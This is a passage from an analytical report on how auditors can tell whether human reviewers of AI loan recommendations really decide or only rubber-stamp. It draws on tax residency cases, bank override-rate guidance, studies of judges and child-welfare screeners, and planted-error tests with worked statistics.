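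Gaps in the records matter too. The Irish directors, for example, could not show how they had judged their staffing. Records can also count against the firm that wrote them, as when the FCA used Link's notes to show that Link's staff had understood the Woodford fund's liquidity problem.

The most closely related arguments about what decision records prove come from tax law, where large sums can depend on whether a board made a decision or only signed it.

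### Approving what others have decided

Companies in the same group often trade with each other across borders, and the prices they choose affect which country taxes the profit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains in its transfer pricing guidelines (2022) how tax authorities should check those prices. A company that takes a risk can expect a higher profit, so a group may have a subsidiary in a low-tax country sign a contract to take on the risk.

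Under the guidelines, the subsidiary must control the risk, and the contract alone is not enough. The subsidiary must be able to decide whether to take the risk and how to respond to it, and it must actually make those decisions. Meetings to approve decisions already made elsewhere do not count, and neither do minutes or signatures. A company that provides money without controlling the investment risk can keep no more than a risk-free return, roughly what a safe government bond would pay.

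Under the OECD's approach, a party can control a risk without making every decision about it. In one of its examples, an investor hires a fund manager who picks all the shares, but the investor still controls the investment risk by deciding how much risk to accept, whom to hire or dismiss, how much authority to give the manager, and how much money to hand over. The lender's managers could similarly show control over the model with records of why they chose it, which loans they let it handle, and how they responded to its results. The six reviewers cannot rely on this example, because their job is to decide individual cases.

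The timing of a record also affects what it can prove. A tax audit may take place years later, when the outcome of the risk is known, so auditors following the guidelines look for evidence that the company committed itself beforehand. For the same reason, an explanation that a reviewer adds to a loan file after the applicant complains is weak evidence.

### Three boards that signed

The United Kingdom can tax a company registered abroad if its "central management and control" is in the UK. Since a 1906 case about the diamond company De Beers, courts have looked at where people actually run the business. An owner who wants a company to count as foreign therefore appoints foreign directors, and the tax authority may argue that those directors only sign what they receive.

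Ron and Gail Wood owned most of a chain of greeting card shops and wanted to sell it. The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually known as *Wood v Holden*, describes how their advisers at Price Waterhouse planned the sale. Eulalia, a dormant Dutch company, bought almost half of the business's holding company for £23.7 million in July 1996 and sold that stake three months later for £30.8 million. Eulalia's only managing director, a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, signed an agreement that Price Waterhouse had prepared, and no document explained the price. The Woods faced tax bills of about £12.3 million if Eulalia was resident in the UK.

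The Woods won. The court reasoned that ABN AMRO's representatives had signed the documents and so must have decided to sign them. Nobody had produced evidence that Price Waterhouse dictated the decision, and the court thought a major bank was unlikely to take orders from a client's advisers. The bank might have known too little to decide well, but a badly informed decision still counted. The lower court judge had allowed for one exception, where directors sign "mindlessly", without even thinking what the documents are.

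Dieter Bock, the owner of the Dutch company Laerstate, lost in the First-tier Tribunal's *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009). Laerstate had a large stake in Lonrho, a British conglomerate, and Bock was Lonrho's joint chief executive in London. Laerstate's other director, Johannes Trapman, signed most of its resolutions. The company's lawyers listed 22 resolutions, notices and signatures, all made outside the UK, and argued that these were the acts by which the company was controlled.

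The tribunal looked beyond the formal acts. Bock had negotiated the important deals, mostly outside board meetings, and the minutes of three meetings he attended did not mention that he was there. In August 1996 he resigned as a director, a few weeks before Laerstate gave notice that it intended to sell its stake to the mining company Anglo American. Both men said that Trapman was then free to decide on the sale.

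Two pieces of evidence outweighed their account. One was a letter that Bock wrote to Anglo's chief executive two days after Trapman signed the notice. In it, Bock recalled telling the chief executive by telephone that he would put Anglo on formal notice to buy "my shares". The other was Trapman's 20-day delay in taking the next step, which Laerstate could have completed on 9 October. The delay held up a payment of £258 million, and neither man explained it. Bock was still negotiating with Anglo during those weeks, and the tribunal concluded that he had told Trapman when to sign.

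The tribunal also described a scale between signing and deciding. The lowest case is a director who signs a document that somebody has left open at the signature page. A slightly higher case is a director who knows that the document is a sale agreement but has no idea whether the price is sensible. The tribunal held that neither has made a decision, because they lack the "absolute minimum" of information that anyone would need to make one. A director who has that minimum and considers whether to sign has made a decision, even if a careful person would have wanted to know more. By this standard, a reviewer who sees that the model recommends a refusal, but not what the applicant earns, has not made a decision.

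The hardest of the three cases is the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020). In 2004, PwC designed a scheme in which three new Jersey companies would buy assets from their parent's group for more than the assets were worth, so that the group could claim larger tax losses. The scheme worked only if the companies were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets. Their directors held four board meetings, the first of which lasted from about 11 am to 4 pm with a break for lunch.

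One director pointed to the words "after consideration" in the minutes as proof that the board had considered the deal. The tribunal that heard the witnesses gave this "formulaic wording" no real weight. It relied more on handwritten notes by Anne Hembry, the administrator who prepared the minutes. She had written that the board would sign "upon receipt of instruction" from the parent, while the typed minutes also referred to authorisation or approval. Her notes covered legal advice, funding and stamp duty, but not whether the purchases were a good idea. The directors agreed that she took accurate notes, so the tribunal concluded that they had never discussed that question.

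A higher tribunal disagreed, pointing to the long meeting, the question about stamp duty, and a discrepancy the directors had spotted in the option papers. The Court of Appeal restored the original ruling because all of this fitted equally well with directors who were checking that they could lawfully carry out an instruction, rather than deciding whether to go ahead with the plan. The directors had also missed an obvious error in the minutes of the parent's 6.30 am meeting, which recorded that the parent had received written requests for money that the Jersey companies did not send until later that day.

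One of the three judges, Lord Justice Nugee, accepted the result but had "very considerable reservations" about the original reasoning. In his view, the only legal question is whether the directors made the decision, and the parent's instruction merely explained why they did. Another judge had no concerns about the reasoning, and the third took no position on Nugee's doubts, so the English courts have not fully settled how much thought a decision requires. Australia's highest court was blunter in 2016, saying that directors who meet only to keep up a "charade of documenting decisions made elsewhere by others" do not make a company resident where they meet.

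Nugee may be right about tax, where the aim is to find out who decided and where, since that doesn't depend on how well informed the decision was. But the lender has reviewers to catch mistakes, and a reviewer who knows too little will not catch many. An audit of AI review should therefore use the stricter standard and look for evidence that the reviewer considered whether the loan was a good idea. The decision in *Wood v Holden* also relied on the assumption that a major bank would not let outsiders dictate to it, which nobody could assume of a reviewer with a target of 4,000 cases a month.

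### Two records of the same refusal

The Jersey directors' legal checks have a close equivalent in lending. A reviewer may confirm the applicant's identity, check that the form is complete and make sure the loan is within the lender's rules, without ever considering whether the applicant can repay it. The log would show several minutes of real work. To be useful, a record has to cover the main question, so it should contain:

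- the reviewer's own view, saved before the recommendation appears
- the recommendation, and the version of the model that produced it
- the documents the reviewer opened, with times
- the reviewer's reasons, whether they agree or disagree with the model
- the decision that the applicant received, and later whether they repaid.

Suppose someone applies for a loan of £6,000 and the model recommends refusing it. Here are two records of what happened next:

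| | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first view | None | 10:19: "Lend. Salary covers the repayments." |
| Documents opened | Not logged | Application and payslips before the recommendation, bank statements after it |
| Time | 21 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Reason | "After full consideration of all relevant information, I agree with the recommendation." | "Statements show £310 a month to a lender missing from the application. With that, the repayments are too high." |
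| Outcome | "Refused" | Refused. The letter gave the second loan as the reason, and the applicant confirmed it. |

The reviewer agreed with the model in both cases, so a count of overrides would not distinguish them. The weak record would fit any refusal the lender has made. The strong one contains a claim that an auditor can check against the bank statements, and it shows that the reviewer changed their initial view because of a fact.

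Even the strong record does not prove that the refusal was right. The recommendation may have prompted the reviewer to look for a reason to refuse, and the reviewer might have missed the second loan if the model had recommended lending. But an auditor can see what the reviewer relied on and challenge it.

The lender could not keep records like this for every file. At 10 minutes each, 24,000 files a month would take 4,000 hours, and the six reviewers have 840 between them. A full record for one file in twenty would take 200 hours, nearly a quarter of their time. Reviewers would know which files were being recorded, because the recommendation would not be there when they started. The records would show how reviewers work when they have to form their own view, which may be better than how they work on other files.

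### Reasons only for disagreeing

Many systems require an explanation only when the reviewer rejects the recommendation. One is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the UK Home Office uses to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests about it. Its *Automating the hostile environment* says the training materials it obtained mention cases about settlement, bail conditions and deportation. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. EIN, an immigration law information service, adds that to reject a recommendation, officials must both write an explanation and fill in tick boxes.

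The Home Office told the ICO that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. A target for acceptances would be much worse, but even without one, rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from taking the easier option. The documents show how the tool works, but not how often its design leads officials to accept a bad recommendation. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool.

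The rule treats agreement with the tool as the normal course, but the review is supposed to test whether agreement is warranted. There is still a sensible argument for the rule, because an official who departs from the normal course should explain why, and the reasons may help the developers fix the tool.

The rule also gives the lender's auditor reasons for the overrides but none for the errors that reviewers missed, because reviewers wrote nothing when they agreed. That month, 720 recommendations were wrong and reviewers made 480 overrides. Even if every override corrected a mistake, reviewers accepted at least 240 wrong recommendations.

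Asking for a reason every time would be fairer, but at one extra minute for each of the 23,520 agreements it would take 392 hours, almost half the reviewers' month. It would also produce thousands of sentences like the one in the weak record. It would be better for the system to pick one agreement in twenty at random, only after the reviewer has approved it, and prompt the reviewer for the main reason before the next file opens. At three minutes each, this takes about 59 hours a month. The reviewer cannot know in advance which files the system will pick, and the log will record whether they had to go back and open the documents for the first time.

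### What the ICO expects in a log

In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO asks organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI system. It also expects a log of reviewers' decisions more generally, including what they considered before making the final decision. That wording is broad enough to cover agreements, though it would be better if the ICO said so directly. An organisation that logged only overrides would have the same lopsided record as the Home Office.

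In its guidance, the ICO treats reviewers as a possible source of error too. It wants organisations to be able to re-review or overturn a decision, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". They can do this only if the log records who made each decision and preserves the original recommendation. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately feeds in misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

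The ICO says less about when reviewers should write their reasons. Colorado's rules let an organisation use evidence of a real review in its defence. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on an October draft of those rules, proposes recording what the reviewer actually considered at the time of the review.

### Text written for the file

The phrase "after consideration" appeared in the Jersey minutes because somebody expected an outsider to read them. Reviewers who know that an auditor will read their notes have the same incentive to appear careful. If the lender requires at least fifty words, reviewers will write fifty words whether or not they have considered the case.

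A computer can easily find copied reasons by counting identical or nearly identical sentences. Some repetition is legitimate, since every refusal of an applicant under the legal age should have the same reason, and a good template saves time. To tell legitimate repetition from the rest, an auditor could check whether a reason from one file would fit ten others chosen at random. "Insufficient affordability" would fit most refusals, while a reason that mentions payments of £310 a month to an undeclared lender would fit only one.

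That check worked better when specific reasons took effort to write. A language model can now read the file and write the sentence about the £310 in a few seconds, whether or not the reviewer has looked at the bank statements. If the lender lets the AI system that made the recommendation also draft the reviewer's explanation, the file will contain the system's reasoning twice, the second time under the reviewer's name. The reviewer may have read the draft and agreed with it, but the explanation is not evidence that they did.

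The Jersey directors had the same problem with human advisers. When they resigned in favour of UK-based directors, the reason recorded in the minutes was "administrative convenience". PwC had suggested that reason, and the tribunal said it "lacks all credibility", since running the companies from Britain would have been easier from the start. The reason was bad enough to show that it was borrowed, but an AI system will usually supply a plausible one.

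Banning AI from the notes is probably unrealistic, and AI can reasonably correct spelling or turn rough notes into a clear letter to the applicant. The lender should also keep the reviewer's own words, even if they are untidy, and mark which text came from the machine. Hembry's handwritten notes were useful because nobody had yet turned them into minutes. The system that made the recommendation should not fill in a blank box meant for the reviewer's reasons.

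### Evidence that is harder to fake

An auditor should give the least weight to anything a reviewer can produce alone and in seconds, such as a ticked box or a general statement of agreement. The time a file stayed open is only slightly better evidence. A list of opened documents is better still, although a reviewer could open them without reading them, or have an AI agent open them.

The order of events is harder to fake if the system records it automatically and neither reviewers nor their managers can edit the record. A reviewer's view saved at 10:19 cannot be a response to a recommendation that first appeared at 10:20, unless the reviewer had another way to see it. Automatic timestamps would also have exposed the mistake in the parent's minutes, which recorded requests as arriving before anyone had sent them.

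Records that other people hold are better still. Bock's letter was persuasive because he wrote it to do business with Anglo, with no thought of a tax tribunal. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Laerstate had lost some of its papers when it moved its office to Curaçao, but did not think the loss put the company at a disadvantage, because Laerstate could have obtained records from the firms it dealt with. At the lender, the equivalents are an email to an employer, an applicant's reply to a question, or a credit agency's correction of an entry that a reviewer had challenged.

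Most loan decisions will leave no trace of this kind, because most applications don't need a telephone call, so its absence from a single file means nothing. But each reviewer signs about 4,000 files a month, and some of those should raise questions that can't be answered from the file alone. If a reviewer has contacted no applicants, employers or credit agencies all month, the auditor should ask what they do when something looks wrong.

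## Override history and why the rate alone misleads

An organisation that reviews AI recommendations can usually say how often its reviewers disagree with the system. Similarly, banks that lend by credit score have tracked for decades how often their staff depart from it. Bank supervisors tend to worry when this rate is high, whereas people who assess AI oversight tend to worry when it is low.

### Approvals below the cut-off and refusals above it

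A bank that lends by credit score sets a cut-off and normally refuses anyone who scores below it. A *low-side override* is a loan to someone below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* is a refusal of someone above it. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks and their examiners, recommended a separate rate for each:

low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

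high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

A single override rate can hide differences in how often reviewers overturn each kind of recommendation. Suppose the invented lender's model recommends 16,000 loans and 8,000 refusals. The reviewers refuse 440 of the people it would lend to, and lend to 40 of those it would refuse. Those 480 overrides are 2% of all cases, but the reviewers overturned 2.75% of the recommended loans and only 0.5% of the recommended refusals.

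The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule for certain kinds of applications. Informational overrides use facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides come from "gut feeling". Banks had to know how many of each kind they made and how well the resulting loans performed. The OCC wanted banks to set maximum override rates and phase out any overrides they could not show to be effective.

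Some banks kept their override rates low by leaving out the hardest cases. They sent everyone who scored between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst, and did not count the analyst's decisions as overrides. The OCC called this inappropriate, because decisions about borderline applicants help show how well the score works. It told banks to use the upper score, 210 in this example, as the cut-off when counting overrides.

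The OCC withdrew the bulletin in its April 2026 overhaul, and the new guidance has no formulas for override rates. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a 2021 handbook for examiners, uses the same two kinds of override. It says that banks typically track how overrides perform by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit. These are some of the rows in its sample report:

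| Score | Approved | Refused | Share of loans that went bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650–674 | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625–649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
| 600–624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| Below 600 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The cut-off appears to be 650. The bank lent to 72 of the 572 applicants below it, a low-side override rate of 12.6%. About eight of those 72 loans went bad, or 11%, compared with 5% of the loans just above the cut-off. The OCC recommends this comparison because an analyst should have a good reason for making an exception, so in theory the exceptions just below the cut-off should do better than the loans just above it.

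These exceptions did worse, but the analysts may still have chosen better than chance. The 500 people they refused might have been much worse risks, and the bank never found out because it did not lend to them. It also has no repayment data for its high-side overrides, in which it refused people despite a passing score.

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examining credit card lenders, describes a high volume of overrides as "equivalent to having no cut-off score". A bank chooses its cut-off to keep expected losses acceptable, and every override weakens that calculation. FDIC examiners therefore check how many overrides a bank makes and of what types, whether managers read the reports, and how the overrides affect loan quality. Both agencies accept that the rate may rise temporarily when a bank adopts a new scoring system.

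Overrides can also lead to illegal discrimination. If staff make exceptions for white applicants but refuse Black applicants with similar scores, the lending may be unfair even if the score is fair. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC had examiners compare such applicants.

### What EU banks have to record

Large banks in the EU can get permission to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. An override in these models usually changes a borrower's risk rating, which affects the capital calculation. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) requires the banks to document every override and the staff responsible, and to analyse how the overridden loans performed, separately for each person who makes overrides. None of the laws on automated decisions discussed earlier requires a similar analysis, although how a reviewer's overrides turned out would be one of the most useful things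 to know about that reviewer.

Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and the Treatment of Defaulted Exposures*, banks should limit overrides that make a loan look safer, but not those that make it look riskier. A safer rating usually reduces the capital a bank needs, so banks have an incentive to override in that direction. The guidelines also cover changes to the model's inputs, since staff could otherwise edit a borrower's details until the model produced the rating they wanted.

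The lender could not copy this rule directly, because refusing a loan is cautious for the lender but a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. An auditor could still identify which kind of override suits the organisation and check those overrides more closely.

Under rules adopted by the European Union (2022), supervisors review a bank's overrides and the justifications for them as part of checking that the model's ratings play "an essential role" in approving credit. A bank that uses its own model to calculate its capital requirements therefore has to show that the model influences its decisions, whereas the laws on automated decisions require organisations to show that their people do.

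### Too many overrides or too few?

Bank supervisors start from a model the bank has tested against years of repayments. If staff often override it, they may be doing favours or chasing sales, but the model may also lack something important. The OCC's handbook allows for this, and says overrides can support a change to the model or the cut-off.

In AI oversight, the reviewer is a safeguard against risks from the model, so a reviewer who never disagrees with it looks like a rubber stamp. The ICO took this view in a 2019 blog post. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because agreement alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

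A lender could face both kinds of supervisor at once, one asking it to justify its 480 overrides and the other asking why there were so few. Neither can judge the number without knowing how often the model is wrong. If the model were wrong in one case in a thousand, nearly all of the 480 overrides would be mistakes. If it were wrong in one case in ten, reviewers would have missed at least 1,920 errors.

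### Two ways to reach 2%

The override rate depends on three things. One is the model's *error rate*, the share of its recommendations that are wrong. The others are the *detection rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the *false override rate*, the share of correct recommendations that they override. Together they give:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

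The first part of the sum is the mistakes that reviewers correct, and the second is the mistakes they introduce. The lender's log contains only the total. Here are two teams that would produce the same 2%:

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who override at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 432 of 720 (60%) | About 14 of 720 (2%) |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 48 of 23,280 (0.2%) | About 466 of 23,280 (2%) |
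| Total overrides | 480 | 480 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 336 | About 1,170 |

The careful team cuts the model's 720 mistakes by more than half, while the random team adds about 450. An auditor who looked only at the override rate could not tell the two teams apart.

Knowing the model's error rate helps a little. With 720 errors and 480 overrides, the detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 67%. To narrow this range, the lender has to measure detection directly, for example by planting errors. The same problem affects any count of how often people say no, including counts of rejected requests from AI agents.

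If all mistakes are equally harmful, overrides reduce the total harm only when more than half of them are right. For a model that is wrong 3% of the time, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by about 32 to 1. Reviewers therefore have to be more than 32 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one for their overrides to do more good than harm.

Even reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reject one correct recommendation in fifty would fall short of that demanding standard. They would correct 432 mistakes and introduce about 466, leaving the lender slightly worse off than with the model alone. If the model improved until it was wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers would have to be 99 times as likely to override an error as a correct recommendation. The standard is lower when a missed error does much more damage than a false override, as it might in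 a decision about whether a child is safe at home.

### When overrides helped and when they hurt

Counsellors in Poland's employment service changed the category the algorithm assigned in 0.58% of cases, according to official figures reported by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Some managers had banned overrides. The counsellors could have caught every mistake only if the algorithm was wrong in no more than 0.58% of cases, and an error rate that low is hard to believe for a tool that relied on a short computerised interview. The override rate is therefore strong evidence that counsellors missed errors, but it does not show whether the changes they made were right.

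Catalonia's figure is harder to interpret. Prison staff there use a tool called RisCanvi to rate how likely prisoners are to reoffend or behave violently, and the ratings influence parole decisions. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's rating in 3.2% of cases. But staff also assess many of the factors that go into the rating. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous can reflect that in those assessments, and then has no reason to override the result.

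A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether people resist bad recommendations. When someone reports a concern about a child there, call screeners see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and examined the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

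The screeners had other information, including what the caller had told them, which may be how they recognised that some scores did not fit. This was an accident in one county, not a planned experiment, and even a correctly calculated score only estimates the danger to a child. The episode is still good evidence that people can catch a system's errors during ordinary work.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the same tool would have made alone. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with the screeners and would have been 20% without them. An auditor who cared about fairness would count the smaller gap as a benefit of human discretion, but it does not prove that the county investigated the right families.

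Hiring managers did worse in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. New employees stayed about 15% longer once firms began using the test. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often passed over a green applicant for a lower-rated one hired people who left sooner. If those managers had useful private knowledge, their exceptions should have led to better results. They may have wanted something other than long service, but in these high-turnover jobs, long service was a large part of what the firms wanted.

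Bail decisions are harder to study because nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) relies on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. The defendants a strict judge detains should therefore resemble some of those a lenient judge releases, and the released defendants' outcomes can help estimate what the detained ones would have done.

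"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events. An average across all the judges would have hidden the few whose overrides improved decisions.

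Newer evidence from another court suggests the opposite. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw a risk assessment in only some cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, but following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different tools, and a judge who does worse than a good algorithm may still do better than a mediocre one.

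The evidence roughly fits the OCC's old distinction between informational and intuitive overrides. The screeners and the best bail judges appear to have used facts the system lacked, while many of the hiring managers and the other judges seem to have trusted an impression. These findings are a good reason to record why a reviewer overrode the system and to check whether the reason was true, although a few studies in courts, hiring and child welfare cannot establish a general rule.

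### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order to sell $444 billion. The trader overrode all 711 warning messages in a pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling.

Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the order through limits that the trader could not override. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order, and several share indices briefly fell. In May 2024, UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for failures in its trading controls. The FCA criticised the firm for having no block that would have rejected the whole order and for letting traders dismiss warnings without reading them.

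The trader had the authority to override the machine and used it 711 times in one go, and so would count as active by the measures many organisations use for AI oversight. Each override showed that the trader had real power, but none reflected any judgement about the order, and the machine was right.

A reviewer can override a credit model's recommendation without considering the applicant. An auditor who finds an override in the lender's log knows that the button works and that somebody pressed it, but not whether that person gave the application any thought.

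### Disagreement for the auditor's benefit

An organisation that can use its override rate as proof of oversight has a reason to manufacture overrides. Colorado's rule that a contrary decision counts as evidence creates this incentive, and so does an auditor who calls a rate "too low".

Suppose the lender has the careful reviewers, who make 432 good overrides and 48 bad ones. An auditor says that a 2% override rate looks like rubber-stamping, so the lender sets a target of 5%, or 1,200 overrides. The reviewers have already overridden every recommendation they had a reason to reject. They now need 720 more overrides from the remaining 23,520 cases, of which only 288 are wrong. If they pick at random, they will correct about 9 mistakes and introduce about 711. The lender's report to the auditor will look better, but wrong decisions will rise from 336 to about 1,040, more than the 720 the model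 would have made with no reviewers.

Reviewers would probably override decisions where a change is easy to defend, such as those on applicants close to the cut-off or people asking for small amounts. The lender could also reach its target without changing any important decision, by counting a new repayment date as an override. Or it could leave a known fault in the model so that reviewers always have obvious mistakes to correct.

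A maximum override rate causes the opposite problem. BankersOnline, a trade website, once told a lender that OCC examiners were rumoured to look for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%. It added that the figure was not in the written procedures and was not a safe rule to follow. A bank that believed the rumour might discourage justified exceptions as its rate neared 10%, or move borderline applicants into a category it did not count.

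Staged overrides may leave a pattern. They might cluster at the end of the month, when reviewers realise they are short of the target, or have vaguer reasons than other overrides. The reviewers' totals might also be too similar. With a true rate of 5% and randomly assigned files, each of the six reviewers would average 200 overrides a month, but chance alone would typically put a reviewer's total about 14 above or below that. If all six finished within two or three of 200, the auditor should ask how the totals came to be so close.

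The lender should not set a target for overrides, because that would create an incentive to meet it. An auditor should treat an unusual override rate as a reason to examine the files, not as a finding in itself.

### Getting more out of the log

The most useful information to add to an override record is the outcome. When reviewers approve loans against the model's advice, the lender can compare those loans with loans to applicants who only just passed, as the OCC recommends. When reviewers refuse applicants the model would have accepted, the lender could lend to a random few of them anyway, or give the files to an experienced loan officer who sees neither the model's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision.

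Repayment data normally takes 18 to 24 months to show whether the applicants a bank accepted were creditworthy, according to the OCC's 1997 bulletin. An auditor assessing this year's reviewers will therefore have to rely partly on second opinions. The same checks should cover a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the model.

Differences between reviewers can provide evidence sooner if the lender assigns files at random. With an average of 80 overrides a month, chance should keep most reviewers between about 62 and 98. If one makes 15 and another 200, they are not applying the same standard, and some applicants' results depend on who reviewed the file. The spread does not show which reviewer is right. The EU's rule for banks suggests checking next how each reviewer's overrides turned out. A month's overrides may be too few for that, but an average reviewer would make nearly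 a thousand in a year. If the lender sends all its self-employed applicants to one reviewer, that reviewer's rate should differ from the others', and the auditor should compare similar cases instead.

Tracking the override rate over time is informative when the model is known to have changed. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 3% to 6%, and the lender discovers this from a random sample of files. If the careful reviewers work as they did before, they will now make about 910 overrides a month, or 3.8%, while the reviewers who override at random will still make 480. A flat override rate is therefore a bad sign when the model gets worse, although even good reviewers may miss a new kind of mistake. When the model improves, the rate should fall, and an auditor who insisted on a stable rate would push reviewers to make more false overrides.

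The lender can also divide the cases by how confident the model was. Credit models are usually less reliable for applicants close to the cut-off. Suppose 4,000 of the month's cases are close calls and contain 480 of the 720 errors. Careful reviewers who catch 60% of errors in both groups would override about 7.4% of the close calls and 0.9% of the rest. Reviewers who override at random would override 2% of each group.

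This comparison is easy to make from the log, but reviewers who can see the model's confidence could produce the right pattern without reading the files, by overriding only the close calls. They would then miss all 240 high-confidence errors. An auditor should therefore examine each override of a high-confidence recommendation. There should be fewer than 200 of them, and the reviewer should be able to point to something in the file that explains each one.

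## Testing reviewers with planted errors and altered recommendations

The lender cannot calculate its reviewers' detection rate from its log, but it can measure the rate with planted errors. A *planted error* is a recommendation known to be wrong, placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard.

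### How to plant an error

At the lender, the test would have five steps:

1. Choose realistic errors. The best source is the model's own past mistakes, which experienced loan officers can find by rereading a random sample of old files. If 300 of the 720 monthly mistakes are wrongful refusals, 25 of every 60 planted errors should be too.
2. Hide them among live cases. Each file gets a new name, address and account number and arrives through the usual queue. Sixty a month is 10 for each reviewer, or about one every two working days.
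3. Stop them taking effect. The system has to hold the decision before it triggers a letter, a payment or a credit check, and keep the case out of any data that will retrain the model.
4. Count the catches, using a rule written beforehand. An override counts, and so does asking a manager about the faulty part of the file. The lender should count overrides for unrelated reasons separately.
5. Compute an interval, because luck affects any result from 60 cases.

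Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a very similar test on breast X-rays. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. Half showed cancer, and half came from women who had no sign of it for at least two more years. The researchers gave the cases invented names and identity numbers, and kept the results out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a planted case.

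Some recycled files without errors are worth including, like the healthy mammograms. If every recycled file contained an error, a reviewer who noticed that a file looked recycled would know, without reading it, that it contained an error.

### Nine catches out of 60

Suppose the lender's reviewers catch 9 of the 60 planted errors, which is 15%. A 95% interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit this result reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, uses the share caught (p), the number planted (n) and z = 1.96:

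(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 9 errors caught out of 60, it gives a range of about 8% to 26%. This rules out a catch rate as high as the 60% of the careful reviewers in the last section, who would typically catch about 36 of the 60.

The lender can now work out how many of its overrides were good. At 15% detection, the reviewers correct 108 of the 720 mistakes, and their other 372 overrides replace correct recommendations with wrong ones. The lender ends up with 984 wrong decisions, compared with 720 without reviewers. Even at the top of the interval, the reviewers would correct 188 mistakes and introduce 292. To break even, they would need to correct 240, a detection rate of 33%.

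These reviewers have some ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. They override 15% of the wrong ones and only 1.6% of the correct ones, so they are about nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. They would need to be 32 times as likely for their overrides to do more good than harm.

A smaller test would have told the lender much less:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval |
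|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5% to 36% |
| 60 | 9 | 8% to 26% |
| 240 | 36 | 11% to 20% |

With 20 planted errors, the lender could not rule out the break-even rate of 33%. Sixty planted errors are enough to judge the team but not an individual reviewer, because someone who caught none of their 10 could still have a true detection rate as high as 28%.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. To check that the planted errors can be spotted at all, the lender could give the same 60 files to experienced loan officers, with no recommendations and 8 minutes per file. If the officers find 54 of the errors, a reviewer with enough time and skill could have found them too, but if they find only 12, the test was unfair.

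The test also assumes that each case has one right answer. Many loan decisions don't, since a sensible loan can still go bad. The lender should therefore plant only errors that several officers independently agree are errors. Such clear errors are probably easier to catch than the model's typical mistakes, so the detection rate for real mistakes may be below 15%.

The interval is also calculated as if the 60 results were independent. If one reviewer made eight of the nine catches, the result is a poor guide to how the team would do after that person left.

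### False guns in real luggage

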